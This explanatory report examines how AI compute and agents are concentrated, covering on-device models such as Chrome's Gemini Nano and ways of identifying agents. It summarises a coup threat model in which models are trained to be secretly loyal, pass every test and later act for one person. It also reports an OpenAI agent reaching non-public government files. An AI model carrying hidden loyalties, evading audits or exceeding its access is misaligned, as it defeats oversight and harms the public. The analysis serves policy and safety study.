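Epoch expects OpenAI and Anthropic in particular to take a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Both companies had the money to keep expanding. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it agreed to rent the whole of its competitor xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The hyperscalers' investment was growing by about 70% a year, and Epoch thought this would let the world's total roughly triple again.

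Epoch illustrates what would happen if the difference lasted. Suppose the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t,

which is about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. They would then have almost no room left to outgrow everyone else. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry to quadruple its computing power each year, and Epoch calculates that investment in chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double annually. At that point either the leading developers' growth slows or AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

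Later figures fit the forecast. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both rates are above the 2.5-fold annual growth in newly sold computing power noted earlier. The comparison is imperfect because spending also depends on price. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, so some of the extra spending may not have bought more computing.

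### The gap between the United States and China

Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips and data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. A separate Epoch study used customs records to estimate where chips end up, whoever owns them. It estimates that 72% of new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

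China has 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's customs data. Export controls keep the most powerful chips out of China, at least officially, and the chips China makes itself are weaker. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

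Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it using satellite images in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and will reach 141,000 by early 2028.

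### How agents can multiply while control narrows

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. For companies with shares s₁, s₂ and so on,

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

H is 1 if one company has the whole market and close to 0 if the market is split among many small ones. Squaring the shares gives more weight to large companies. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same H, which is easier to picture. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an H above 0.18 is highly concentrated.

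Suppose five providers run a million agents, divided among them roughly as computing power is divided among the five developers in Epoch's estimates. A few years later there are ten million agents, and the first and third providers have grown fastest.

| Provider | Agents before | Share | Agents after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280,000 | 28% | 4,500,000 | 45% |
| B | 260,000 | 26% | 1,200,000 | 12% |
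| C | 200,000 | 20% | 3,500,000 | 35% |
| D | 160,000 | 16% | 500,000 | 5% |
| E | 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 | 3% |

The index before the growth is

0.28² + 0.26² + 0.20² + 0.16² + 0.10² ≈ 0.22,

and afterwards it is

0.45² + 0.12² + 0.35² + 0.05² + 0.03² ≈ 0.34.

The number of agents has risen tenfold, and even the slowest-growing provider runs three times as many as before. But the market has become more concentrated, going from the equivalent of 4.5 equal-sized companies to 2.9. Someone who looked only at the total, or only at each provider's growth, would miss this.

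The index also depends heavily on who is included. Epoch's medians for the five developers give 0.22 if they make up the whole market. They have 38% of all AI computing power in use, so if the market includes every other user and those users are all small, the index falls to about 0.03. Ownership of that computing power is more concentrated than its use, with an index of at least 0.12, because Google owns a quarter and four other companies own 46% between them. The leading developers look like an oligopoly, rather than a few large customers among many, if smaller developers' chips can't do the same job as theirs. For the most capable agents they mostly can't, because the smaller developers don't have the models.

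### A small number of places to regulate

Concentration makes regulation easier, because a government could not inspect every business that uses agents but can give orders to a handful of companies. It could require them to check who their customers are, report unusually large jobs or cut off a user. For some rules, chip owners are a better target than developers. A rule for the five developers would cover perhaps 38% of the world's AI computing power, while one for the five hyperscalers would cover 71% and reach many people who run open-weight models on rented machines.

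The United States already regulates this way to some extent. Its export controls on chips did not stop Chinese developers from renting them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026. Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region then had spare capacity, and Reuters reported that the developer of the GLM models had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. These are press reports about companies that have reasons to keep quiet, but they suggest that regulating companies that rent out chips can slow down a developer in another country.

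Enforcement depends on information that governments mostly lack. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't know how China uses computing power without something like the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who is behind an account. Cloud companies are well placed to make similar checks because they bill their customers and can end a rental at any time.

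Chip sales are harder to control than rentals because the maker has little say over who uses a chip once it has shipped. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference of more than $3 billion consistent with smuggling. Regulation through suppliers also does little about small models that run on people's own machines.

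Most governments have no such companies under their jurisdiction. The United States receives 72% of new computing power, so American officials have far more places to intervene than officials elsewhere. When the US government briefly banned overseas access to Fable 5 in 2026, users abroad had no say in the decision.

### A workforce that doesn't have to be persuaded

The same concentration could help someone take power. Tom Davidson, who made the early estimate of how many workers GPT-4's chips could run, develops this argument with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that even dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out decisions, and that enough of them can stop a coup by refusing. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group, or even one person, could act without their cooperation.

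Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to her, so that they pass every test but act for her once the army or the civil service depends on them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, develop weapons and break into networks until nobody could stop the group.

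Copying makes the second of these especially worrying. A conspirator who wants a thousand officers on her side has to approach them one by one, and any of them may report her. All copies of a model have the same weights, so a loyalty she trained into the model would be in every copy. She would need to corrupt only one training run, and could then run as many loyal workers as her chips allowed. A developer that can run millions of agents for customers could use that capacity for its own purposes.

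Davidson and his co-authors are writing about AI more capable than today's, which would surpass people at the work a coup needs. Epoch tested the leading models in 2026 and found that none could replace a member of its staff. An army also needs people or robots on the ground. But the hardware for a very large AI workforce may exist before the models are good enough. If so, the workforce could appear as quickly as a developer can install a new model.

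A developer that rents its chips also depends on a cloud company that could switch them off. Microsoft or Amazon might notice if a customer stopped serving the public and used all its rented chips for an unexplained project. But their staff would have to recognise what was happening, and their contracts would have to let them act. SpaceX and Google own most of the chips that their AI divisions use, so their leaders would face one fewer check.

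These dangers complicate the case for regulating through a few suppliers, because the head of the government doing the regulating might also misuse AI. A president with the power to make five companies cut off criminals could use it against opponents too. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want limits on governments as well as on companies. They recommend rules that forbid AI systems from assisting a coup, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several separate institutions access to the best systems. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one provider, which would become harder if the market came to look like the second half of the worked example, because it requires several capable providers.

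### Whether open models and competition prevent this

Open models are an objection to this view, since anyone with the hardware can run one and the best trail closed models by only a few months. They weaken a developer's ability to cut people off, but they do less to stop a group from gaining power by running more copies than others can, because a group with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies of the same open model. The largest open models also need data-centre hardware, most of which belongs to the same five owners.

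Derivatives also don't add many independent developers. Alibaba trained the base Qwen model and chose its data, no matter how many versions other people publish. The Open Source Initiative points out that when a developer publishes weights without the data and code, its decisions become defaults for everyone who builds on those weights. Popularity has also brought in little money so far. China's six leading AI companies, several of which publish their weights, together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. They may struggle to pay for enough chips to keep up.

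The steep fall in the cost of running models is better evidence of competition, because such a fall would be surprising if a few companies could charge what they liked. But two companies can compete hard on price even if they have no other rivals, and a customer who pays less for an agent has no more influence over what its developer trains into the next version.

The leaders also change. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost their dominance of open-model downloads within three years. Coding agents' shares have shifted even faster. The AI Wire reports that Anthropic's Claude Code generated 67.8% of the agent traffic on Hugging Face in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. A few heavy users may account for part of these swings, and almost a quarter of July's traffic came from programs that Hugging Face had not yet identified. Still, swings this large suggest that customers are not locked in.

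An index calculated for one month can't show how often the leading company changes. If a different company leads every year, none of them can safely neglect its customers, and a high H is less worrying than it looks. Turnover is much less reassuring about coups, since a group with a short but large lead might need only a few months to carry one out.

Customers can switch models more easily than they can switch the companies that own the chips. Hugging Face notes that popular programming tools such as VSCode and Cursor work with both open and closed models, and services such as OpenRouter let developers change models without signing a new contract. But OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in early 2026, and those two companies already supplied most of Anthropic's computing power. A business that moves its agents from OpenAI to Anthropic may find that they still run in the same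 company's data centres.

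## Whether models on phones and computers leave their makers' control

The agents that businesses rent run in data centres, but a phone can run a small model with no connection. If a company puts such a model on a hundred million phones, each phone holds a copy of the weights. The company still controls those copies if it can change or delete all of them, so their number alone doesn't show that capability is leaving its makers' control. The best-documented case is Gemini Nano, a family of small models that Google puts on Android phones and in its Chrome browser.

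### How a phone runs a model

The weights have to fit into the phone's memory alongside everything else it is running. A model with 4 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, 4 gigabytes at one byte and 2 gigabytes at half a byte. Compressing the weights makes the model somewhat less accurate. In *Gemini Nano on Android*, a 2026 talk by Google's Florina Muntenescu and Oli Gaymond, Gaymond said the smallest useful models are about 1 gigabyte and the ones Google ships are 3 to 4 gigabytes.

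A model's speed on a phone depends largely on the AI processor, a part of the phone's chip designed for the multiplications that make up most of the model's work. Software can also make a model faster. By July 2026 Google had given the third version of Gemini Nano "multi-token prediction", which lets a model propose several tokens ahead. The change made the model more than 50% faster on Google's Pixel 9 phones and saved 130 megabytes of memory, according to ケータイ Watch's *Pixel 9/10のAI処理が50％高速化、130MBのメモリー節約と電池持ちを改善するグーグル「Gemini Nano v3」新技術とは* (2026).

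Android apps share one copy of the model. An app sends its prompt to AICore, a part of the operating system that runs the model and returns the answer. If a hundred apps each brought their own 4-gigabyte model, they would fill 400 gigabytes. AICore keeps each app's requests separate, and under the rules in force in August 2026 it accepted them only from the app on the screen, so a developer couldn't use it for an agent that works in the background for hours. Gaymond said that using the model 10 or 20 times a day was no concern for the battery, but that running it nonstop would drain the phone fairly quickly. Phones with Gemini Nano therefore add very little to the workforce of agents that Li and Bye estimate from data-centre chips.

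Developers can also combine a model on the phone with one on a server. Google offers a service that uses Gemini Nano where the phone has it and otherwise sends the request to a larger model in the cloud. Users may not know which model answered. When someone at the talk asked where the assistant on an Asus phone worked out the temperature outside, Muntenescu said only that she expected it was on a server.

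### Capable, installed and used

Google's most recent count for Android is from April 2026, when McCullough (2026) wrote in *Gemma 4* that Gemini Nano had become "available on over 140 million devices". "Available" could mean that the phones can run the model or that they already hold a copy, and the figure doesn't show how many owners use it. Jetstream's *Pixel 11 to Feature Next-Gen Gemini Nano 4* (2026) gave the same figure for devices that Gemini Nano "powers", a word that suggests the model is in use.

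The 140 million is also not a world total, because it leaves out computers running Chrome, as well as Apple's devices, which have their own on-device models. Turning off Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, frees about 7 gigabytes on a Mac, according to Cuevas's *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model*.

Larger published figures measure other things. Gaymond said that Google's older on-device models reach more than a billion devices. Those models do narrow jobs, such as reading the text in a photograph, and can't follow written instructions. In *The Gemini app is now available on lower-memory Android devices*, Google announced that its assistant would reach "hundreds of millions more people" with basic phones. That figure measures the app's reach, not the number of phones with a model on them. Sales figures for "AI phones" and "AI PCs" count machines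 with a suitable chip, whether or not anyone installs a model.

Chrome is an example of how far apart these stages can be. A computer is capable if it meets Google's conditions, which by August 2026 included about 20 gigabytes of free disk space, an unmetered connection and "sufficient" performance, according to Android Authority. A computer that meets them may still have no model. Chipp.in, a technology blog, found no model file on a test machine with Chrome's on-device AI switched on. An installed model may only check pages for scams in the background, without the computer's owner ever prompting it.

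### The file that Chrome installed

In May 2026 many people learned that they had a copy of Gemini Nano. Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and lawyer who blogs as That Privacy Guy, reported in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Chrome was downloading the model without asking. On 23 April he had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated privacy test, in which a program opened websites and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. Six days later, he noticed that the profile contained a 4-gigabyte file named weights.bin.

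According to the Mac's own log of file changes, which Chrome can't edit, Chrome created a folder for the model at 16:38 on 24 April and moved the finished file into it 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Hanff also found matching records in Chrome's settings and in the logs of Google's update software. Chrome had measured the computer's graphics memory to decide whether it qualified. A reporter for Engadget then found the same file on his own Mac, according to *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*. There is therefore good evidence that the file arrives without a prompt.

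It is less clear what started the download. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), a download usually starts when a website or browser extension calls one of Chrome's AI functions. On a new profile with scam detection switched on, a site can sometimes start it just by checking whether a function is available. Hanff's program was visiting websites, so one of them may have started the download. He blames a setting that Google switches on remotely to allow background downloads. Under either explanation, the computer's owner did not choose to start the download.

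Windows users who deleted the file reported that Chrome downloaded it again, and that they had to change an advanced setting or remove Chrome to stop this. Hanff argues that the practice breaks European privacy law, which generally requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device. The law makes an exception for storage that is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested, but Hanff thinks it doesn't apply here because Chrome works without the model.

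Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model powers scam detection without sending data to the cloud. It said Chrome removes the model when a computer runs low on resources, and that in February Google had begun rolling out a setting that lets users remove the model and stop further downloads. 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* found the setting on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome. The setting addresses the complaint about deletion, at least for people who have it. Google didn't explain why Chrome downloaded the model without asking first, although it advises web developers to warn users how long such downloads take.

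### How an assumption turned into a count

Hanff also wanted to estimate the carbon emissions from sending out the file, and for that he needed a number of devices. Google doesn't publish one. He therefore worked through three cases, which he called illustrative: 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion devices. He assumed 0.06 kilowatt-hours of electricity per gigabyte and 0.25 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, so each download causes

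4 × 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.06 kilograms.

Multiplying by 500 million devices gives 30,000 tonnes. The calculation works for any number of devices, so the result isn't evidence that there are 500 million.

Hanff used 500 million devices as the middle of three assumptions, but by the end of his article he wrote that Google had put the file on about that many "by my mid-band estimate". Agarwal, writing for Digital Trends, kept the figure hypothetical and reported what the emissions would be if 500 million devices received the file. AI Law Wiki (2026), however, stated as fact that the model had gone to "hundreds of millions" of users' devices, and PixelMind AI's *Chrome Caught Silently Installing 4GB Gemini Nano on Users' Devices* put the number in the "billions". AI Law Wiki also wrote that the file arrived within 14 minutes of the profile's creation, but the profile was a day old and the installation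 took 14 minutes.

The real number could still be large. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* calls Chrome the "widest-reaching deployment" of Gemini Nano, though that may refer to the range of machines rather than their number. Hanff's three cases correspond to about 3%, 15% and 30% of Chrome's users. Many of those users have Chrome only on a phone, and Google describes the download as being for desktop computers. In the billion-device case, far more than 30% of the computers that run Chrome would therefore have to hold the model, and all of them would need enough memory and disk space. Sceptics of large totals can cite this case as evidence that a published figure can grow without anyone counting more copies.

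### What Google can still do to the copies

Chrome checks for a new version of the model each time it starts. An update replaces the whole file, and the next request goes to the new model. Websites can't check which version they are using. Chrome also deletes the model if the disk gets too full or an employer's policy forbids it, and it may do so in the middle of a task. On Android, Google's *About Android AICore* says that the phone keeps the old version for up to three days after an update so it can switch back if the new one fails. Google also has terms of service for apps that use the phone's model.

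These powers give Google most of the control that a company has over a model on its own servers. Google can fix a weakness in Gemini Nano on every device that connects, or withdraw the model, though it could also spread a mistake the same way. But it gives up the ability to see what people do with the model. Google says that AICore never sends it this data, and Muntenescu and Gaymond said that AICore keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing them, though the app that sent the prompt may keep both. If someone uses Gemini Nano to write fraudulent messages, Google has no record that would lead it to ban them. Some screening can happen on the device instead. Hanff found that Chrome had installed several smaller models along with Gemini Nano, including some that check text for safety.

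An open-weight model that somebody downloads and runs alone is different in nearly every respect.

| | Model on the maker's servers | Gemini Nano on a phone or in Chrome | Open-weight model installed by its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when it changes | The maker | Google, when the device is online | The user |
| Who can remove it | The maker | Google or, where there is a setting, the user | The user |
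| Whether the maker can see prompts | Yes | No, according to Google | No |
| Whether it works offline | No | Yes | Yes |

The distinction between the last two columns isn't absolute. The maker can't update or remove a model on a device that never goes online. On Hanff's Mac, the weights file belonged to the user, who could presumably copy it to another folder, where Chrome's updates wouldn't affect it. Running that copy outside Chrome would take some skill.

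Few people have a reason to try, because Google publishes a closely related family of models, Gemma 4, with open weights and a permissive licence. Gemma 4 is the base of Gemini Nano 4, the newest version, and code written for Gemma 4 also works on phones with Nano 4, according to *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026). Google can replace Nano 4 on every phone that has it, but it can't recall Gemma 4, because its weights are public.

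Google's control over the models on its phones does little to prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. If Gemma 4 turned out to help people commit a serious crime, deleting Nano 4 from every phone would achieve little, because a criminal could use Gemma 4's public weights. But most phone owners will never install a model themselves, so Google decides which model they have and what it does. This is the kind of control that concerns people who worry about concentrated power.

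### Why recent phones miss out on new versions

The same power determines which phones get new features. By late August 2026, Gemini Nano 4 ran on only seven phones, four of them Google's and three Samsung's (Keverenge, 2026, *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*). Nano 4 has a "Full" size for harder tasks and a "Fast" size for quick replies. According to Android Authority, Google claims that the Fast size runs up to four times as fast as earlier versions and uses up to 60% less battery. On phones, versions of Gemini Nano summarise recordings, correct writing, suggest replies, translate and flag likely scams. Google's general interface for app developers accepts text and images but returns only text.

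Google's more ambitious features, called Gemini Intelligence, can order food or book a ride through other apps. They require a phone with at least 12 gigabytes of memory, an approved chip, an on-device Nano model and a record of few faults. These requirements rule out many cheaper phones, including Google's own Pixel 10a. The memory requirement makes sense for a model of 3 to 4 gigabytes. If the phone had to keep all 4 gigabytes in memory, the model would take up a third of the memory on a 12-gigabyte phone and half on an 8-gigabyte one, before the owner opened any apps.

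Hardware doesn't explain every exclusion, though. In May 2026 Google required the third version of Nano. Its own Pixel 9 phones, less than two years old, had only the second, while another maker's phone, the vivo X200, already had the third. Android Authority's *Gemini Intelligence exposes the problem with Google’s 7-year Pixel promise* pointed out that Google hadn't said whether the obstacle was technical or commercial, and that owners could do nothing about it. By July the Pixel 9 was running the third version on the same hardware, though Google's engineers may have needed those months to make it fast enough.

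Having the model on a phone didn't guarantee access to the features. When Google extended Gemini Intelligence to more phones, Kumari's *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels* listed the Pixel 10 and several Samsung phones, but not the Pixel 9. Access also depended on the owner's country and language. The seller can therefore still decide what owners may do with a model they paid for, even when it is on their phones.

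### What a home computer can run

People who install open-weight models themselves avoid these decisions, and a good computer can run much more capable models than a phone can. Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open ones that fit on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The comparison used two sets of exam-style questions, an index that combines several tests, and a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. It found that these open models matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

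Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, from July 2025, is one of the models behind that finding. At half a byte per weight, its 30 billion weights need about 15 gigabytes. It scored 53 on the combined index, one point more than OpenAI's o1, which had come out less than eight months earlier. But o1 did better on graduate-level science questions, by 75% to 71%, and in the ranking by votes. GPT-5 came out about a week after Qwen3 30B and scored 69 on the index. So a lag of eight months could still mean a large difference in ability between models available at the same time.

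Epoch AI warns that the lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. A possible example in its data is Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which is about the size of the larger Gemini Nano models. In August 2025 it scored 61% on the science questions, slightly better than OpenAI's o1-mini had done 11 months before. But on a broader exam it scored 52%, far below o1-mini's 74% and close to the 50% of Claude 2.1, a model from November 2023. A phone-sized model could thus be 11 months or nearly two years behind, depending on the test.

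Epoch's comparison ends in August 2025, which makes it old for this field. Its later estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months can't replace it, because that estimate covers open models of any size, including those that need dozens of data-centre chips. The 2025 result supports the view that capability spreads beyond control, because a model on a gaming computer doesn't depend on a cloud provider. But the lag gives defenders more time to prepare for such models than for the largest open ones. The result also doesn't show how many people run them.

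A new comparison between frontier models and models that run on one graphics card would help most if it included tests of dangerous abilities, such as AISI's hacking tasks, as well as general exams. If the small models trailed the frontier as closely in hacking as they did on exams, limits on who can rent large numbers of chips would protect people for less than a year. Those limits would be much more useful if small models lagged by several years.

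The missing numbers are simpler for models that companies manage. Google could report how many phones and computers hold a current copy of Gemini Nano, and how many ran it in the past month at the owner's request. Devices could report only a count of uses, so Google wouldn't need to read any prompts. Apple could do the same. Both could also report the share of requests that phones pass on to servers, which would show how much of the AI people use on their phones runs on the device. If most requests still go to a data centre, even a billion installed copies would do little to reduce people's dependence on the companies that own the chips.

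## Whether anyone can find and identify the agents that are running

Agents act on other people's systems, where they log in to websites, edit records and spend money, while a model on a phone mostly answers its owner. To hold somebody responsible for what an agent does, an outsider has to know that it is an agent, who runs it and what that person has allowed it to do. Developers, cloud companies, employers, websites and regulators can each see some of this information. Self-hosted agents are the hardest to see, because people run them on computers they own or rent instead of through a developer's service.

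### Developers and cloud companies

A company that runs agents on its own servers has the most complete view of what they do. It can store every instruction, every command the model writes and every result that comes back. The record of one agent's run is called a trajectory.

Keeping these records doesn't mean anyone reads them in time. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, twelve weeks later, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *What Also Happened*, OpenAI said it had since reviewed its agents' past activity and notified dozens of outside organisations.

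The amount of material makes the delay easier to understand. According to an attendee's notes on a talk by two OpenAI researchers, published by benarent, the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in involved more than 7 billion trajectories and 3 million GPU-hours. That is about 1.5 seconds of GPU time per trajectory. A person who spent a minute on each trajectory would need about 58,000 years of full-time work.

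Developers that sell access to a model see somewhat less. The text of an agent's session, including its commands and their results, passes through their servers, but the customer may be another software company whose users the developer doesn't know. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs an agent on it, the developer sees nothing.

A cloud company knows who rents each machine, how hard the machine is working and which addresses it contacts. It doesn't normally inspect what its customers' programs are doing, so an agent may look like any other software. Outsiders can sometimes trace agents back to a cloud company, though. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes a large group of agents that spent eleven days trying to answer questions about places in China using Amap, a Chinese map service. The investigators traced the agents' code to Tencent's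 cloud, and the set-up was consistent with the one used for Tencent's own AI models, Hunyuan. The agents' calendars also suggested an East Asian time zone.

Some of the agents identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude, but Eicher and colleagues think this was probably wrong. A model produces its name from patterns in its training text, as it does any other answer, so the name is weak evidence of who made the model. Tencent could have found out from its account records, which outsiders don't have.

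### How companies keep track of their own agents

A company controls the accounts and permissions its agents use, so it can keep an inventory of them. Gartner recommends software that searches a company's applications for both approved agents and those that staff have set up on their own. Each entry should record the agent's purpose, permissions and connected tools, and the people responsible for it, according to Exame (2026). The company can then set stricter rules for an agent that changes customer records than for one that summarises documents, and remove agents nobody needs.

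Few organisations think they have reached this point. Gartner reports that 13% believe they have the right governance for their agents. The organisations judged themselves, and Gartner doesn't say in its announcement how many it asked or what counted as "right". The result is close to IBM's figure of 18% for organisations with a complete and current inventory, though both companies sell help with the problem.

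Gartner (2026) also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will withdraw autonomous agents or give them less freedom because of governance gaps they discover only after something has gone wrong. A good inventory should help enterprises find those gaps earlier, but it can't cover an agent that an employee runs on a personal laptop with a personal account. Gartner warns that banning agents pushes staff towards doing this, so an employer with strict rules could have an inventory that looks complete but misses more of the agents its staff are running.

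Even when an agent is listed, the company using it may not be able to see how every part of it works. Many businesses build agents on another company's platform, which relies on a third company's model. The business can't inspect the model, and the company that runs the platform can't foresee everything its customers will do with it.

### What the AI Agent Index found

Outsiders can also read what developers publish. The most thorough survey of this is the AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, which describes agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers used language models to search for candidates, compared the results with earlier lists and consulted two experts on Chinese products. They tested each of the 95 candidates against three sets of conditions:

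- The system had to show four properties of an agent: working with little supervision, pursuing complex goals, changing things in its environment and coping with loosely worded tasks.
- It had to matter, which it could show through 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on the software site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments.
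- It had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming.

The 30 that passed were 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each, 1,350 in total, and found nothing public for 227 of them, or 17%.

Safety was much less well documented. Eight of the 45 fields cover matters such as built-in safeguards, testing and known incidents, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56%. The share was 66% for the business platforms, 60% for the browser agents and 44% for the chat applications. Claude Code was the only system with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot and Manus each had information in one.

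Four products had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but the introduction and main discussion both give the number as four. Most other developers relied on tests of the underlying model, if they published any. Such tests can miss dangers that come from the agent's tools and permissions. A model that gives harmless answers in a chat may still delete the wrong files once it can run commands.

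Nearly all the agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Evaluators could therefore learn a lot about most of the market by studying these three model families, and their developers could in principle see much of the text the agents process. A fault in one family could also affect many products at once.

For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. The business platforms generally leave this disclosure to their customers. Only 20 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and 12 either gave users no record of their use or only notified them when they reached a limit.

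These findings describe what companies publish, since Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents. A company with a blank field may have done careful work and kept it private. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Although the Index is the best survey of the field, it leaves out internal company agents, agents that only write code, and frameworks that programmers use to build their own agents. It therefore misses most self-hosted agents, which are the hardest for outsiders to see.

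### Identifiers and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to close such gaps. One is an agent identifier, which works rather like a car's number plate. Whoever deploys an agent gives each running copy its own identifier, and the agent's software attaches it to messages and web requests so that recipients know an agent sent them. The identifier can also point to a record of who is responsible for the agent. A product name such as "ChatGPT Agent" can't identify a particular copy, because thousands of people may be using the product at once.

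The deployer also keeps an activity log, which records the agent's inputs, outputs and tool use along with the time and the identifier. If a shop later finds a fraudulent order, it can give the identifier to the deployer, who can look up what the user asked for and what the agent did in that session. Chan and colleagues also discuss software that monitors an agent's activity in real time and can step in before the harm is complete.

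These measures are simplest where one company runs the agents for many customers. A person who runs an agent at home can leave out the identifier and turn off or delete the log. Chan and colleagues therefore consider what the companies that supply computing power and tools could record. Those records would cover many self-hosted agents, because most still need a rented machine, a paid model or somebody else's website. But they would also give the companies a lot of information about their customers, and Chan and colleagues warn that this could harm privacy and concentrate power.

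### Names, addresses and signatures

A website receives an agent's requests for pages, but not its instructions or log. Each request comes from an IP address and usually carries a user-agent string, a line of text that is meant to identify the program, but the sender can write anything in it.

In one week of October 2026, the security company Cequence counted 414,210 visits to an online marketplace that falsely used the name of a well-known consumer agent, according to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026). All of them came from attackers trying stolen passwords on the sign-in page, and all failed. That was about one and a half times as many visits as Cequence counted from all real agents across five industries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that 63% of visits under the names of Perplexity's agents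 were attempts to find passwords, keys and similar secrets, though this doesn't show that Perplexity was involved. Cequence sells protection against such traffic and counts only visits to its own customers' sites, but even one example on this scale makes a count based on names unreliable.

IP addresses are harder to fake than user-agent strings. If a developer publishes the addresses its agents use, a site can check each visitor's address against them. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of 30 agents had a stable user-agent string and published addresses. Another six used a Chrome-like string and home or local addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (2026) lists official addresses for several agents that run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers. Requests that Claude Code makes from a user's computer can't be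 verified this way because they come from the user's address.

Cryptographic signatures give stronger proof and don't depend on the address. They work in four steps:

1. The operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of the request, such as the address of the page and the time.
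3. The website looks up the operator's public key.
4. It uses that key to check the signature, which fails if somebody has altered the signed parts or used a different private key.

An attacker can easily copy a user-agent string, but can't produce a valid signature for a new request without the private key. Including the time in the signed data lets a website reject a request that an attacker recorded and sent again the next day.

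At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only system in the Index that signed its requests. Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, also signs them. HUMAN Security, which protects websites, used these signatures and its own research to identify Muse, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. In October, Muse sent 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN counted and ChatGPT Agent sent 15.9%, so about three-quarters came from agents that can sign. That is encouraging for websites, but HUMAN can count only the agents it recognises, and it would count a disguised agent as a person.

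A signature also gives a site less information than a full identifier would. It shows that OpenAI's or Meta's agent sent the request, but not which customer gave the instructions or whether they were honest. Meta writes that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity" to the sites it visits, so a site that doesn't check signatures could mistake the agent for its user.

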